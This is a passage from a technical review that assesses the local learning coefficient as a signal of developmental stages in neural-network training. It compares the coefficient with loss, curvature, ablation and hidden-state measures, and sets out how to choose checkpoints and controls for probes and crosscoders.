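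The data may also explain much of the difference in drift. Inputs are active 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30% of the time at 0.7, so the loss and its curvature should be roughly 2.3 times larger at 0.3. When the sampler's pull towards the checkpoint dominates, the estimate is proportional to the curvature and would grow by the same factor. The write-up gives no sampler settings, so this explanation is a conjecture. Running a plateau search on the low-sparsity runs would be a proper test for false alarms.

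A third group of toy-model runs comes from *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025). Lakkapragada trained 60 networks for 4,500 steps and estimated the LLC at 100 checkpoints in each, to test how the change in free energy across a transition relates to the time the transition takes. Lakkapragada dated the transitions from the smoothed loss curve, counting any segment that made up at least 10% of the run's total fall in loss. The line fitted to this relationship sloped upwards with this method but downwards with a simpler one without smoothing, so Lakkapragada called the experiment inconclusive. Dates taken from the loss are also a poor check on the LLC, because the LLC estimate tends to jump wherever the loss drops.

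### Grokking

In grokking, a network suddenly generalizes long after it has fit its training data. For example, a network learning to add numbers modulo a prime soon gets every training example right but fails on new ones for a long time, until its test accuracy rises sharply. The training loss is close to zero well before that rise, so a change in the LLC estimate during the rise can't simply be the result of a large drop in training loss.

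The LLC should also move in the opposite direction to the toy model's. Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. Their estimated curve fell as generalization began, which fits this account. They computed the curve from the training data alone, so test accuracy is an independent way to date the change. The plateau rule puts a boundary at the peak, so this counts as a hit even though the choice of γ affects the curve's height.

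Test accuracy may improve only after much of the structural change has happened, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes earlier work in which researchers reverse-engineered a network that had grokked and found that its circuit for modular addition had grown gradually while test accuracy was still poor. Accuracy jumped once this circuit had taken over and the network was removing the components that memorized examples. If the same happens in Cullen and colleagues' networks, a fall in the LLC at the start of generalization could mark the removal of these components more than the formation of the circuit. Studying how the circuit forms would then require checkpoints from before the boundary.

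Lakkapragada studied grokking in a much larger set of runs. The prime was 53, which gives 2,809 possible sums, and each network trained on a random 40% of them. Of 500 networks, 168 grokked, and Lakkapragada estimated the LLC of each of these once before grokking and once after. Two estimates per run can show that the LLC changed, but not whether the LLC curve turned when test accuracy rose.

Lakkapragada computed the LLC only for networks that grokked, although the other 332 networks would have made a good control group. If the LLC changed by a similar amount in networks that had trained for just as long without grokking, the change would not be specific to grokking.

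The purpose of the two estimates was to test an analogy with chemical reaction rates. If F_i is the free energy at the memorizing checkpoint i and F_j is the free energy at the generalizing checkpoint j, the hypothesis is

j − i ∝ exp(β_eff · (F_i − F_j))

where β_eff is a constant that depends on settings such as the learning rate. A plot of the logarithm of the waiting time against the free energy difference gave a line with a negative slope and a poor fit. Lakkapragada regards this as consistent with the hypothesis, but with a positive β_eff the formula implies a positive slope. The analogy has another weakness. Reaction rates depend on the height of the barrier between two states, and the difference between their energies does not determine that height. Wang and Zhu's formula for escape times likewise includes the barrier. Lakkapragada names the estimation of such barriers as a task for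 future work.

The paper also tests the estimator on simpler models, with mixed results. For linear networks that pass 100 inputs through r hidden units, the exact LLC is 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates has the terms 87.3r − 0.429r², so the coefficients are about 13% and 14% too small. An error of that kind does not change the order of the networks. For polynomials of increasing degree, the estimates fell below half the number of coefficients, and further below when the inputs came from a narrower interval. A likely explanation is that high powers of small inputs hardly affect the loss. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x²⁰ never exceeds one in a million, and the sampler cannot distinguish such a weak direction from a flat one. Lakkapragada instead attributes the low estimates to extra degeneracy created by the restricted inputs. This is less likely because two different polynomials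 cannot agree on a whole interval, so restricting the interval creates no exact degeneracy.

### Transient structure in in-context regression

Some structures appear during training and then disappear. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied networks that first learn a general method and later replace it with memorization. Each training sequence contains 16 pairs of an eight-dimensional input x and a number y, and the network has to predict each y from the pairs before it. Each sequence has one hidden vector t, called a task, which is one of M fixed tasks, and y equals t · x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.125.

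A network can solve this problem in two ways. It can estimate t afresh from the pairs it has seen, by ridge regression:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

Here X holds the earlier inputs, Y holds their y-values, and I is the identity matrix. This works for any task, including new ones. Alternatively, the network can memorize the M tasks and average them, weighting each by how well it fits the sequence so far:

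t̂ = Σ p_m t_m, with p_m ∝ exp(−Σ_j (y_j − t_m · x_j)² / 2σ²)

This is more accurate on the training tasks but worse on others.

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights at values of M from 1 to 32,768, and with an unlimited supply of tasks, and measured the loss on new tasks throughout training. With M between 16 and 128, this loss first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose as the network specialized. Its lowest point dates the switch without using the LLC. With M at 362 or above, the networks approached ridge regression and stayed close to it. At 182 and 256, they ended up in between.

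The networks' outputs on the training side confirmed the detour. The team recorded every checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 sequences and looked for the directions in which they varied most. The two main directions accounted for only 27.5% of the variation, but the second correlated with the difference between memorization and ridge regression, even though the analysis used no information about either method.

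They used the LLC to explain why the detour happened, not to find when it happened. They estimated it from fully trained networks, using those with small M to represent memorization and those with large M to represent ridge regression. The LLC of the memorizing solution rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the values of M where the detour began, which agrees with the trade-off in the free energy formula. However, the estimate unexpectedly stopped rising above M = 32, which the team thinks may mean that the networks memorized the tasks incompletely. The formula also implies that networks should always leave ridge regression eventually, but those above the threshold never did during training.

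Estimates from the end of training cannot show whether the LLC curve flattens or turns when the network abandons ridge regression. Estimating the LLC along each checkpoint series in the same design could test this. Networks trained on very few tasks go straight to memorization, and those trained on very many never leave ridge regression, so both groups could serve as controls. A boundary at the time of the switch would be convincing if it appeared in networks with M between 16 and 128 but not in the controls.

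### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns from rewards instead of correct answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the LLC to this setting by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable average return and the agent's own.

The agent's behavior determines which data it sees, and this complicates the theory. To estimate the regret of a policy w from an episode that an earlier policy v generated, the paper multiplies the episode's regret by

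π_w(a₁)/π_v(a₁) × π_w(a₂)/π_v(a₂) × …

where π(a) is the probability that a policy gives to each action taken. These weights correct the average but can vary widely. If every action in a 20-step episode is 10% more likely under the new policy, the episode counts 6.7 times. A few episodes can then dominate an estimate.

In the experiment, an agent looks for a piece of cheese on a grid. In about a third of the training episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. In the training run the paper illustrates, the agent first moves up and left with equal probability wherever it starts. Later it heads for the top-left region by a fixed route, passing through the cheese if it can. In the last phase it goes straight to the cheese. Arrows on the grid show these policies, so a reader can identify the phases without the LLC.

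Regret falls steeply and the estimated LLC rises steeply at both changes of policy, so the LLC marks both. An analyst could also have found them from the regret curve, as with the loss in the toy model. The run therefore shows that the LLC can follow structural change in a different kind of learning, but not that it detects changes that don't appear in performance.

### Sorting the outcomes

The table compares the evidence by how each experiment dated the change and whether it included a control.

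| System and source | How the change was dated | Behavior of the LLC | Test for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, Chen and colleagues | Shape of the weights, known loss levels | Hits: rose in all eight kinds of transition | No count of jumps between transitions |
| Toy model, informal experiments | Effective rank, emergence of features | Possible hits at clean rank jumps; possible miss at feature emergence | Larger drift without superposition, but no plateau search |
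| Toy model, Lakkapragada | Smoothed loss | Cannot sort: dates not independent of the estimate | None |
| Grokking, Cullen and colleagues | Test accuracy | Hit: fell from a peak as generalization began | No count from runs without grokking |
| Grokking, Lakkapragada | Training and test accuracy | Cannot sort: one estimate before and one after | LLC not estimated in the 332 runs that did not grok |
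| In-context regression, Carroll and colleagues | Loss on new tasks | Cannot sort: estimates from the end of training | Suitable control runs, but no comparison of LLC curves |
| Gridworld, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* | Maps of the policy | Hits: rose at both changes | No count of rises within a phase |

The hits in the first and last rows are for rises in the LLC, but on a staircase the plateau rule puts boundaries on the flat steps between the changes. In grokking, the boundary is a peak at about the time the network's behavior starts to change. A date from the LLC curve can therefore mark the middle of a quiet period in one system and the start of a change in another, and one has to decide which to expect before matching boundaries to events.

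None of the experiments gives a false-alarm rate for the plateau rule, so its hits do not show how likely a boundary in a new network is to mark a structural change.

### Matching and prediction

All the successful matches are retrospective. The researchers had the whole run and compared the LLC curve with a change they had already identified. An analyst doing this can still choose the sampler settings, the amount of smoothing, which event to compare and how close a match has to be, and may, even in good faith, settle on choices that produce a match. To make a prediction, the analyst has to fix these choices and commit to a result before anyone examines the network's structure or behavior.

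Several of these papers make a different kind of prediction. The reinforcement-learning theory predicts that agents will move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, as the gridworld agent did. It predicts the order of the stages, but not the step at which one ends. Wang and colleagues used an LLC curve to predict that one induction head had already specialized in code at the checkpoint they examined, then checked this by ablation.

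It is harder to forecast when a future transition will happen, because an LLC estimate describes the loss surface around the current weights and contains no direct information about a distant solution or the barrier in front of it. Cullen and colleagues make the same distinction for grokking, where the LLC is used to rank the two solutions by statistical preference, while the optimization dynamics determine when the network moves between them. Lakkapragada's formula concerns waiting times, but it requires the free energy after grokking, so it can't be used before grokking happens.

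The plateau rule also finds a boundary only after the network has passed it, because showing that a curve is flat at step 10,000 requires estimates from later checkpoints. If the slope is fitted over a window that extends 20% beyond that step, even an analyst monitoring the run live can't identify the boundary before step 12,000.

A toy model would be enough for a prospective test. An analyst could fix the sampler settings and the boundary rule on a few runs, apply them to new seeds without looking at the weights, and record the boundaries. A second person would date the changes from the polygons alone. Comparing the two lists would show the rule's hits, misses and false alarms as a blind detector. To test the rule as a forecast, the analyst would have to predict the step of the next change from only the early checkpoints, which is a stricter test.

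*Understanding AI from the Inside* found no case of the LLC predicting a transition in advance and calls the current evidence for it "largely retrospective". The survey makes the same criticism of nearly all demonstrations that internal changes lead to changes in behavior. Researchers typically study the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it and then apply that measure to earlier checkpoints.

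## How the coefficient compares with other signals of change

In the toy model and the gridworld, the LLC estimate jumped where the loss or the regret dropped, so an analyst could have found those changes without it. Estimating the LLC takes thousands of gradient steps at each checkpoint, which is worthwhile only if the estimates show changes that don't appear in measurements requiring less compute. Most of the evidence on this comes from Hoogland and colleagues' two transformers, because researchers have computed several other signals on the same training runs.

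### Loss and weight norm

Computing the test loss takes only forward passes and requires no knowledge of what the network is learning. In the regression transformer, the loss clearly shows two of the four LLC boundaries, at 1,000 and 40,000 steps, but barely changes around the other two, at 126,000 and 320,000. The language model's boundaries are harder to see in its loss.

Computing the loss on different data can reveal some of the hidden stages. Wang and colleagues found that the language model's results on code from GitHub make the development of induction easier to see. They also compared its predictions with those of two smaller transformers. One had no attention layers, so it could learn only pairs of adjacent tokens, and the other had a single attention layer. The first comparison highlights the stage in which the language model learns pairs, and the second highlights the stage in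 which it learns longer sequences. Apart from training the two small models once, these methods take no more computation than the ordinary loss. But the analyst has to guess which data or which simpler model will reveal a stage, whereas estimating the LLC on ordinary text requires no such guess.

The weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, takes even less compute because it requires no data. Hoogland and colleagues plot it beside the loss and the LLC for both transformers but don't use it to set stage boundaries. One weakness is that the norm can change while the network's function stays the same. Suppose two consecutive linear layers each have a squared norm of 50, giving a joint norm of 10. Doubling the weights of one and halving those of the other raises the norm to 14.6 but changes neither the network's output nor its exact LLC.

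### Curvature

The Hessian's trace is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Neither requires labels for the structure one hopes to find. Hoogland and colleagues computed both for the regression transformer on a batch of 1,024 examples, and the two measures revealed only one of the four boundaries found with the LLC.

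The curvature and the LLC estimate rise together until about 20,000 steps, when the curvature begins to fall. The LLC estimate keeps rising until 40,000. Both then fall until about 120,000 steps, when the curvature starts to rise again. This last turn is presumably the boundary that the two methods share, since the LLC boundary is at 126,000. This boundary is clearer in the curvature, because the LLC estimate falls in the stages both before and after it.

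If so, only the boundary at 320,000 steps appears in neither the loss nor the curvature. The LLC estimate falls by 44.1 in the stage before it, about ten times the typical spread between sampler seeds, and hardly changes afterwards. This is good evidence that the LLC curve levels off there.

The comparison uses the LLC boundaries as the standard, so a "missed" boundary shows only that two measurements disagree. The turn in curvature at 20,000 steps counts against the Hessian only if nothing important happened in the network then.

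The measures disagree because a few steep directions can make up most of the Hessian trace. The loss 500w₁² + w₂² has curvatures of 1,000 and 2, a trace of 1,002 and an LLC of 1. Replacing w₂² with w₂⁴ lowers the LLC to 3/4, but it lowers the trace by only 0.2% and leaves the largest eigenvalue unchanged. Halving the coefficient of w₁² instead cuts the trace almost in half and leaves the LLC at 1.

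LLC estimates also depend on curvature, but the steepest directions affect them much less than they affect the trace. If γ equals nβ, a quadratic direction with a curvature of 2 contributes 0.33 to the estimate, and one with a curvature of 2,000 contributes 0.50, although the second adds a thousand times as much to the trace. The regression estimates and the trace moved in opposite directions between 20,000 and 40,000 steps, which is evidence that the pull towards the checkpoint had not turned the estimates into a rescaled trace.

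Computing the full Hessian is impractical for a large network, because its size grows with the square of the number of weights. Wang and colleagues estimated the trace for the language model with random vectors v whose entries are 1 or −1:

trace(H) = average of vᵀHv

Averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v with entries of ±1 estimates the trace of the Hessian H. Each diagonal entry of H is multiplied by the square of an entry of v, which is 1, while the other entries get random signs and average out to zero. A program can compute Hv without forming H. Wang and colleagues used 50 vectors and 100 data samples, and describe the compute required as comparable to that of the LLC. The trace appears to need fewer steps, with 50 such products in place of the 4,000 sampling steps that Hoogland and colleagues used for each checkpoint. It is also easier to tune, because changing the number of vectors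 or samples affected the noise but had little other effect on the results.

For the whole language model, the trace shows the boundaries at 900 and 8,500 steps but not the one at 6,500, where the LLC estimate starts to fall slightly, by 1.57. That boundary matters despite the small change in the estimate, because the network develops its previous-token heads in the next stage. After 17,000 steps, the LLC estimate nearly levels off while the trace continues to rise.

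When the trace and the LLC estimate agree, the result is useful evidence because the two methods are unlikely to share the same errors. The trace uses second derivatives at one point, while the LLC estimate uses losses and gradients at many nearby points.

Wang and colleagues tried two related measures, including the trace of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix is the Hessian one would get if the model's own predictions were the true data distribution. Its trace followed a similar curve to the Hessian trace but was noisier, partly because they had to generate new text from the model at every checkpoint.

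The Hessian's rank, the number of directions with nonzero curvature, has a closer theoretical link to the LLC, since at a minimum of the loss the LLC is at least half the rank. Estimating the rank requires a threshold below which a curvature counts as zero. The estimated rank barely changed early in training with a fixed threshold of 500, and the curve was hard to interpret with a threshold that followed the largest eigenvalue. Wang and colleagues regard both results as inconclusive. A threshold of 500 also excludes directions that contribute substantially to the LLC estimate. At the sampler settings of Hoogland and colleagues, a direction with a curvature of 100 contributes 96% of its full amount.

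### Curvature and ablation for single heads

Both methods also work on single components. The traces of individual heads partly separate the head types that the weight-refined LLC distinguishes. In the first layer, the size of its trace distinguishes the current-token head, and the traces of the two previous-token heads stay on a plateau until these heads' connections to the induction heads are strongest. In the second layer, the trace of induction head 1:7 peaks later than the rest, but the trace of the other induction head, 1:6, resembles that of a multigram head.

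The main problem with the traces is instability. Several heads have noisy plateaus instead of clear peaks, and head 1:6 has a second peak that could be a real change or an artifact. On code, the traces were even noisier and added no clear information, although some earlier runs with less compute gave cleaner curves. On this network, the LLC curves showed more clearly than the traces when single heads changed.

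Unlike the coefficient, an ablation score measures how much the loss rises when a head's output is replaced. Wang and colleagues tried replacing it with its mean, with zero, and with the head's output on another text. Each method requires forward passes for each head, but no gradients and no sampler to tune. The scores of the two previous-token heads rose in the fourth stage, when the induction heads form, and the current-token head's score also had a distinctive rise. Ablation scores can therefore identify some of the same heads as the coefficient with less compute.

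A head's ablation score measures how much the network depends on its output, while its weight-refined LLC measures how precisely its weights have to be set. A head could be essential and still have a low LLC if many settings of its weights worked equally well. The two curves can therefore change direction at different training steps even when both measurements are correct.

An ablation can also test a specific hypothesis. Hoogland and colleagues zeroed the language model's positional embedding, which encodes where each token stands in the text, and measured the loss at 13 positions. This made a negligible difference until the boundary at 900 steps and increased the loss after it. The test confirms the boundary with little computation, but only for an analyst who already suspects that the model's use of position changes.

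### Two signals from hidden states

Two newer methods use only hidden states, the activations that a network passes from layer to layer. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, attaches a small statistical model to the hidden states while the network trains. The model is a mixture of K bell-shaped clusters that share a learned precision β, the inverse of their variance. It does not influence the network. When the hidden states are not spread out enough, the best fit stacks all K clusters at their mean. The stack becomes unstable when β exceeds

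β_c = 1 / (largest variance of the hidden states in any direction)

and the clusters then separate along that direction. The signal is the ratio β/β_c, which passes 1 when the clusters become narrower than the spread of the hidden states. It needs no labels and no knowledge of the mechanism.

In a network that grokked modular arithmetic, the ratio passed 1 within about 40 steps. By step 100, it indicated that the stack was unstable, about 8,400 steps before test accuracy began to change. In runs where the representation gradually collapsed under DINO, a method for training image models without labels, the ratio changed eight epochs before cluster accuracy did. The pattern did not appear in the negative control, a network trained to predict how images had been rotated.

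An early signal may give the wrong date for a stage boundary. Yang's theory predicts when the stack becomes unstable, but the visible change can come much later. In the grokking runs, the delay depended strongly on weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights. The fitted power law implies that doubling the weight decay shortens the delay by 57%. Without weight decay, none of three runs generalized. Finding the checkpoint where generalization begins would still require another measurement.

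The ratio also depends on the probe's starting precision and learning rate. If a network only doubled the magnitude of its hidden states, the ratio would quadruple until β adjusted. Yang's language-model experiment trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of a frozen Pythia model, so it provides little evidence about how the ratio behaves across a language model's own checkpoints.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, do follow a language model through training. For each document and layer, they compute two numbers from the hidden states. One measures how far the document's average lies from that of other documents, relative to the variation within the document. The other measures how many directions that variation occupies. Together they define a point x, which moves as the text passes through the layers. If v is the move from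 one layer to the next, the model is

v_(next) = α · v + F(x) + noise

where F is the average move expected at that position. The inertia coefficient α measures how far the previous move carries over to the next. It was 0.287 for a group of 156 untrained networks and about zero for eight trained models.

Song and colleagues measured 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, running one forward pass on each of 96 documents per checkpoint. Between steps 256 and 512, α fell abruptly to near zero, and the share of deep-layer points in the region typical of trained models jumped from almost none to the vast majority. α varied far less at later checkpoints, so in this run it marks one early transition but helps little in dividing the rest of training into stages. Song and colleagues consider the jump consistent with sudden changes such as the formation of induction heads, but they did not test whether the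 same event causes both.

### Other quantities from the same kind of sampling

Sampling the weights around a checkpoint can reveal more than an average loss. If the losses on two examples rise and fall together across the sampled weights, training on one should help with the other. A Bayesian influence function measures this as

influence of example i on example j = −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

where ℓ is the loss on an example and Cov is the covariance over the samples. A negative value means that giving example i more weight lowers the loss on example j.

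Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predict that influence can peak or change sign at a transition. Suppose the posterior divides its probability between an old solution and a new one, with shares p and 1 − p. The division adds

p · (1 − p) · (change in average ℓ_i) · (change in average ℓ_j)

to the covariance. If the new solution lowers the two losses by 0.4 and 0.5, the extra term is 0.05 at an even split but only 0.002 when one solution has 99% of the probability. The peak therefore falls in the middle of a transition, while a plateau in the LLC curve can fall between two transitions. The argument assumes that the samples cover both solutions, which a sampler held close to one checkpoint may not do.

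Lee and colleagues tested the prediction on a two-layer linear network that learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. At first the example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow", since both are animals. It became harmful to learning "sparrow" when the network began to separate mammals from birds, and its influence peaked as the two groups' hidden states split apart. Retraining the network without "dog" gave a similar pattern. Removing an example briefly had the largest effect when its estimated influence peaked.

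In Pythia models, Lee and colleagues found that the influence between tokens that continue a repeated sequence began to grow at about step 128 and peaked near step 30,000. Earlier research had found a similar course for the induction circuit. Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model with extra weight on repeated sequences. The extra weight sped up the formation of induction heads much more when it was introduced as the circuit was starting to form than when it was applied earlier. Influence can be computed between any two examples without labels, but for the Pythia result they had to sort tokens into classes first.

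A susceptibility generalizes this idea from one example to any gradual shift in the data. It measures how the average loss of the sampled weights would respond to the shift. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* applies it to a transformer that predicts the motion of colliding particles, with a shift towards states in which the total collision force is larger. When the sampler varied only the attention heads, the susceptibility changed from positive to negative as the loss on colliding particles dropped rapidly. When it varied the whole network, the susceptibility stayed flat. The analyst therefore had to choose both the right shift and the right component. Finding when the change happened takes less computation with the loss on colliding particles, but the susceptibility adds evidence that the attention heads contributed to it.

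The paper's lattice experiment compares the susceptibility with signals that take less compute. The susceptibility suggested that training on lattices with fewer occupied sites would make connected paths easier to learn, and retraining confirmed this. The loss, the size of its gradient and the overlap between two gradients did not give the same prediction as clearly, although the overlap had some structure similar to the susceptibility's.

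Sampling takes most of the compute needed to estimate a susceptibility, so testing several shifts takes little more compute than testing one. An analyst who is already running chains for an LLC series could also store the loss on each example and compute influences from the same samples. The chains would need to sample well for both purposes, and the susceptibility paper includes no systematic test of how its results depend on the sampler's settings.

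### Which signals share a training run

The table lists what each signal requires and what researchers compared it with on the same run.

| Signal | Main cost per checkpoint | What the analyst must choose | Compared on the same run with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | Forward passes | Nothing beyond a test set | LLC, in both transformers |
| Weight norm | Reading the weights | Nothing | Plotted beside the LLC, in both transformers |
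| Hessian trace | Hessian-vector products | Number of vectors and samples | LLC, in both transformers |
| Head ablation | Forward passes for each head | Heads and replacement output | Weight-refined LLC, in the language model |
| Bifurcation ratio | Fitting a small probe | Layer and probe settings | Test accuracy, cluster accuracy |
| Inertia coefficient | 96 forward passes and a fit | A set of long documents | Share of points in the trained region |
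| Influence function | Sampling chains | Examples or classes of tokens | Retraining without an example |
| Susceptibility | Sampling chains | A shift in the data, often a component | Loss and gradient measures; loss on collisions |

The comparisons in the last four rows do not include an LLC curve, so they cannot be used to rank those signals against the LLC or against one another. The lead of 8,400 steps in grokking and the jump before step 512 in Pythia-1.4B come from different networks and concern different events. The signals could be tested together because Pythia's checkpoints are public and researchers have already estimated LLCs on several of its models. Computing all the signals at the same Pythia-1.4B checkpoints would show whether the LLC curve also turns between steps 256 and 512, and which later changes appear in only one signal.

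## Choosing which checkpoints to compare with probes and features

Training probes or sparse autoencoders at every checkpoint of a long series takes too much work, so an analyst has to pick a few. In the main studies of how features develop during pretraining, researchers chose checkpoints without using the LLC. A selection procedure based on LLC boundaries is therefore a proposal, although researchers have used most of its steps separately.

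### How feature studies have picked checkpoints

Sparse autoencoders trained at different checkpoints number their features independently, so a feature found at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at the next. Matching features across checkpoints is error-prone, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes, because dictionaries trained with different random seeds learn partly different features. Yang's experiments with an autoencoder trained on a frozen Pythia model suggest a reason. At 5% of the autoencoder's training, Yang ranked its features by purity, meaning how consistently each one responded to a single part of speech. The top tenth ended training with an average purity of 0.82, against 0.47 for the bottom tenth. Yang attributes each feature's early direction partly to initialization noise. Two autoencoders can therefore learn different features even from the same network.

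A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. If a_c(x) is the activation at checkpoint c on input x, the crosscoder computes

f(x) = ReLU(Σ_c E_c · a_c(x) + b)

and rebuilds each checkpoint's activation as

â_c(x) = D_c · f(x) + b_c

All the checkpoints share the feature values f(x), but each checkpoint has its own encoder E_c and decoder D_c. Column i of D_c is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c. Training penalizes long columns, so a feature absent at a checkpoint gets a column close to zero there, and the column's length measures the feature's strength.

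In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time, so they had to choose the checkpoints carefully. They plotted accuracy on subject–verb agreement over training, along with the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, with a smaller bend at 1 billion. They chose those three points and the final checkpoint at 286 billion tokens (roughly steps 64, 500, 2,000 and 143,000). In OLMo-1B, the activations kept changing long after accuracy had mostly levelled off at 33 billion tokens, so they added the last checkpoint, at 3 trillion.

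Their results show that the choice of checkpoints can change the conclusion. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would hurt the model's preference for the correct verb, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. One Pythia feature that responds to "man" had 52% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. Comparing only the first two checkpoints would suggest that the feature had disappeared, while comparing only the first and last would suggest that it had been present throughout.

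Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, spread their checkpoints over the whole run instead. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, including all 20 before step 10,000. Most of the features that were not already present at initialization began to form around step 1,000. Some features formed abruptly and others gradually. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so no single boundary could mark when all the induction features formed.

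Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a third method in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, starting each checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous checkpoint's. This kept the feature numbering continuous and cut the later autoencoders' training by more than 95%. Most features formed gradually in their experiments too.

Bayazit and colleagues' method guarantees that a change in accuracy on the chosen task lies between the checkpoints, but that accuracy is then no longer independent evidence of when the change happened. Finding LLC boundaries doesn't require a task, but the property under study may not change near any of them.

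### Locating boundaries and dating the change

The Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, advises students in its course notes to pick 8 to 15 checkpoints at logarithmic intervals, some before the concept emerges and some after, and to train a probe at each. An LLC series can start from a similar set of checkpoints, and the plateau rule then gives the candidate boundaries.

A coarse grid of checkpoints can skip a whole stage. Twelve checkpoints spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from step 100 to step 50,000 are 76% apart, and two neighbors fall at about 5,200 and 9,200. The third stage of Hoogland and colleagues' language model runs from 6,500 to 8,500, entirely between them. If the LLC estimate changes evenly within each stage, it rises by about 6.4 over the interval before this gap, 1.9 across the gap and 7.0 over the interval after it. The slope falls across the gap but stays positive,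 so the analyst should add checkpoints wherever the slope dips, even if it doesn't reach zero. Seven extra checkpoints in the gap would be 7% apart, and three of them would fall inside the third stage. At 4,000 sampling steps per checkpoint, the 19 estimates would take about one and a half times as many steps as the training run.

The analyst should date the change in the probe or feature without looking at the LLC curve. One workable date is the step at which the measurement has made half of its total change. As an invented example, suppose a probe tests whether the current token has already appeared in the text. Its accuracy is 0.60 up to step 8,500, 0.70 at 10,000, 0.80 at 12,000, 0.88 at 17,000 and 0.90 at the end. The halfway value is 0.75, which the probe reaches at about step 10,950, interpolating with steps on a logarithmic scale.

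The date needs an uncertainty interval. Retraining the probe with several seeds and resampling the test examples gives one, but the interval should never be narrower than the gap between the checkpoints on either side of the date, here steps 10,000 and 12,000. This gap may be wide in public checkpoints. Pythia's jump from step 512 to step 1,000, so the start of feature formation in those models can be dated only to within about a factor of two.

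Some measurements have no meaningful halfway date. If accuracy grows in proportion to the logarithm of the step from step 1,000 onwards, the halfway date depends on when training stops. It is about step 7,100 in a run that stops at step 50,000, and about step 22,400 in one that continues to step 500,000. A property that appears and later fades needs separate dates for its rise and its fall.

Dating a feature requires a measure of its strength at each checkpoint. A crosscoder supplies one in the length of the decoder column. Xu and colleagues offer another, which needs no matching between dictionaries. They take the 25 text positions that activate a feature most strongly at the end of training and go back to earlier checkpoints with the same texts. At each one they compute

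M(t) = average similarity among those 25 activations − average similarity among random activations

M rises as the activations for related texts move closer together. It compares activations only with others from the same checkpoint, so applying the same rotation to all of them would leave M unchanged.

It is better to compare plateau boundaries with the start and end of a change than with its halfway date, which can mislead. In the invented example, accuracy had completed 10% of its shift by about step 8,900 and 90% by about step 16,300, and these dates lie within 10% of the boundaries at 8,500 and 17,000. The halfway date, 10,950, is not within 10% of either boundary, so a simple matching rule would record a miss, even though the change happened in the stage between them, as one would expect if plateaus are pauses. The analyst can take one checkpoint from before the start of the change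 and one from after its end. If the LLC curve of a single attention head turns, that head's output is a natural place to put the probe.

### A pair and a control for induction

To study induction in the language model, one would compare the checkpoints from steps 8,500 and 17,000, the start and end of the stage in which its induction heads form.

A difference between these two checkpoints proves little by itself, because almost any measurement will change somewhat over 8,500 steps of training. A control pair with no boundary between its checkpoints gives an estimate of how much change to expect from training alone. Steps 20,000 and 40,000 can serve as the control because both lie in the last stage, where Hoogland and colleagues found no significant changes. The number of steps doubles in both pairs, which makes them easier to compare because networks usually change more slowly as training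 goes on.

The pairs also need a similar change in loss. Many properties become easier to read from the activations simply because the network predicts better, and a control pair whose loss barely changed would underestimate this effect. The table gives the loss changes for four pairs. Those marked "about" assume that the loss falls linearly with the logarithm of the step within each stage, and an analyst should measure them instead.

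| Pair of steps | Ratio | Fall in test loss | Changes found in that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,500 and 17,000 | 2.0 | 0.40 | Induction heads form |
| 20,000 and 40,000 | 2.0 | about 0.22 | None significant |
| 17,000 and 50,000 | 2.9 | 0.34 | None significant |
| 2,000 and 4,000 | 2.0 | about 0.43 | Common sequences, use of position, heads begin to connect |

No pair in the last stage matches both the ratio and the loss. The pair at 2,000 and 4,000 comes close on both, but it is a poor control for induction. In that stage, the heads that later form the induction circuit begin to read from and write to the same directions before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably change. The practical solution is to use two controls from the last stage, one matched on the ratio and one nearly matched on the loss, and to trust a difference only if it exceeds the differences in both controls.

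If m is the probe's accuracy or a feature's strength, the quantity to report is

[m(17,000) − m(8,500)] − [m(40,000) − m(20,000)]

In the invented example, accuracy rises by 0.28 across the induction stage and by about 0.01 in the control, a difference of 0.27. Dividing each rise by the fall in the model's loss gives 0.70 per unit of loss for the induction stage and about 0.06 for the control, so better prediction alone would not explain the difference. If the probe is already near 100% accuracy, it has little room to improve in the control, and the probe's loss is a better measure than its accuracy.

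The last stage is a control for induction but may not be one for other properties. Hoogland and colleagues say their list of changes is not exhaustive. When Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC of single heads on the predictions of a one-layer model, the estimates for second-layer heads began to fall in this stage. Someone studying how the network predicts simple sequences would need to look for a control period with less change.

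### How often dates agree by chance

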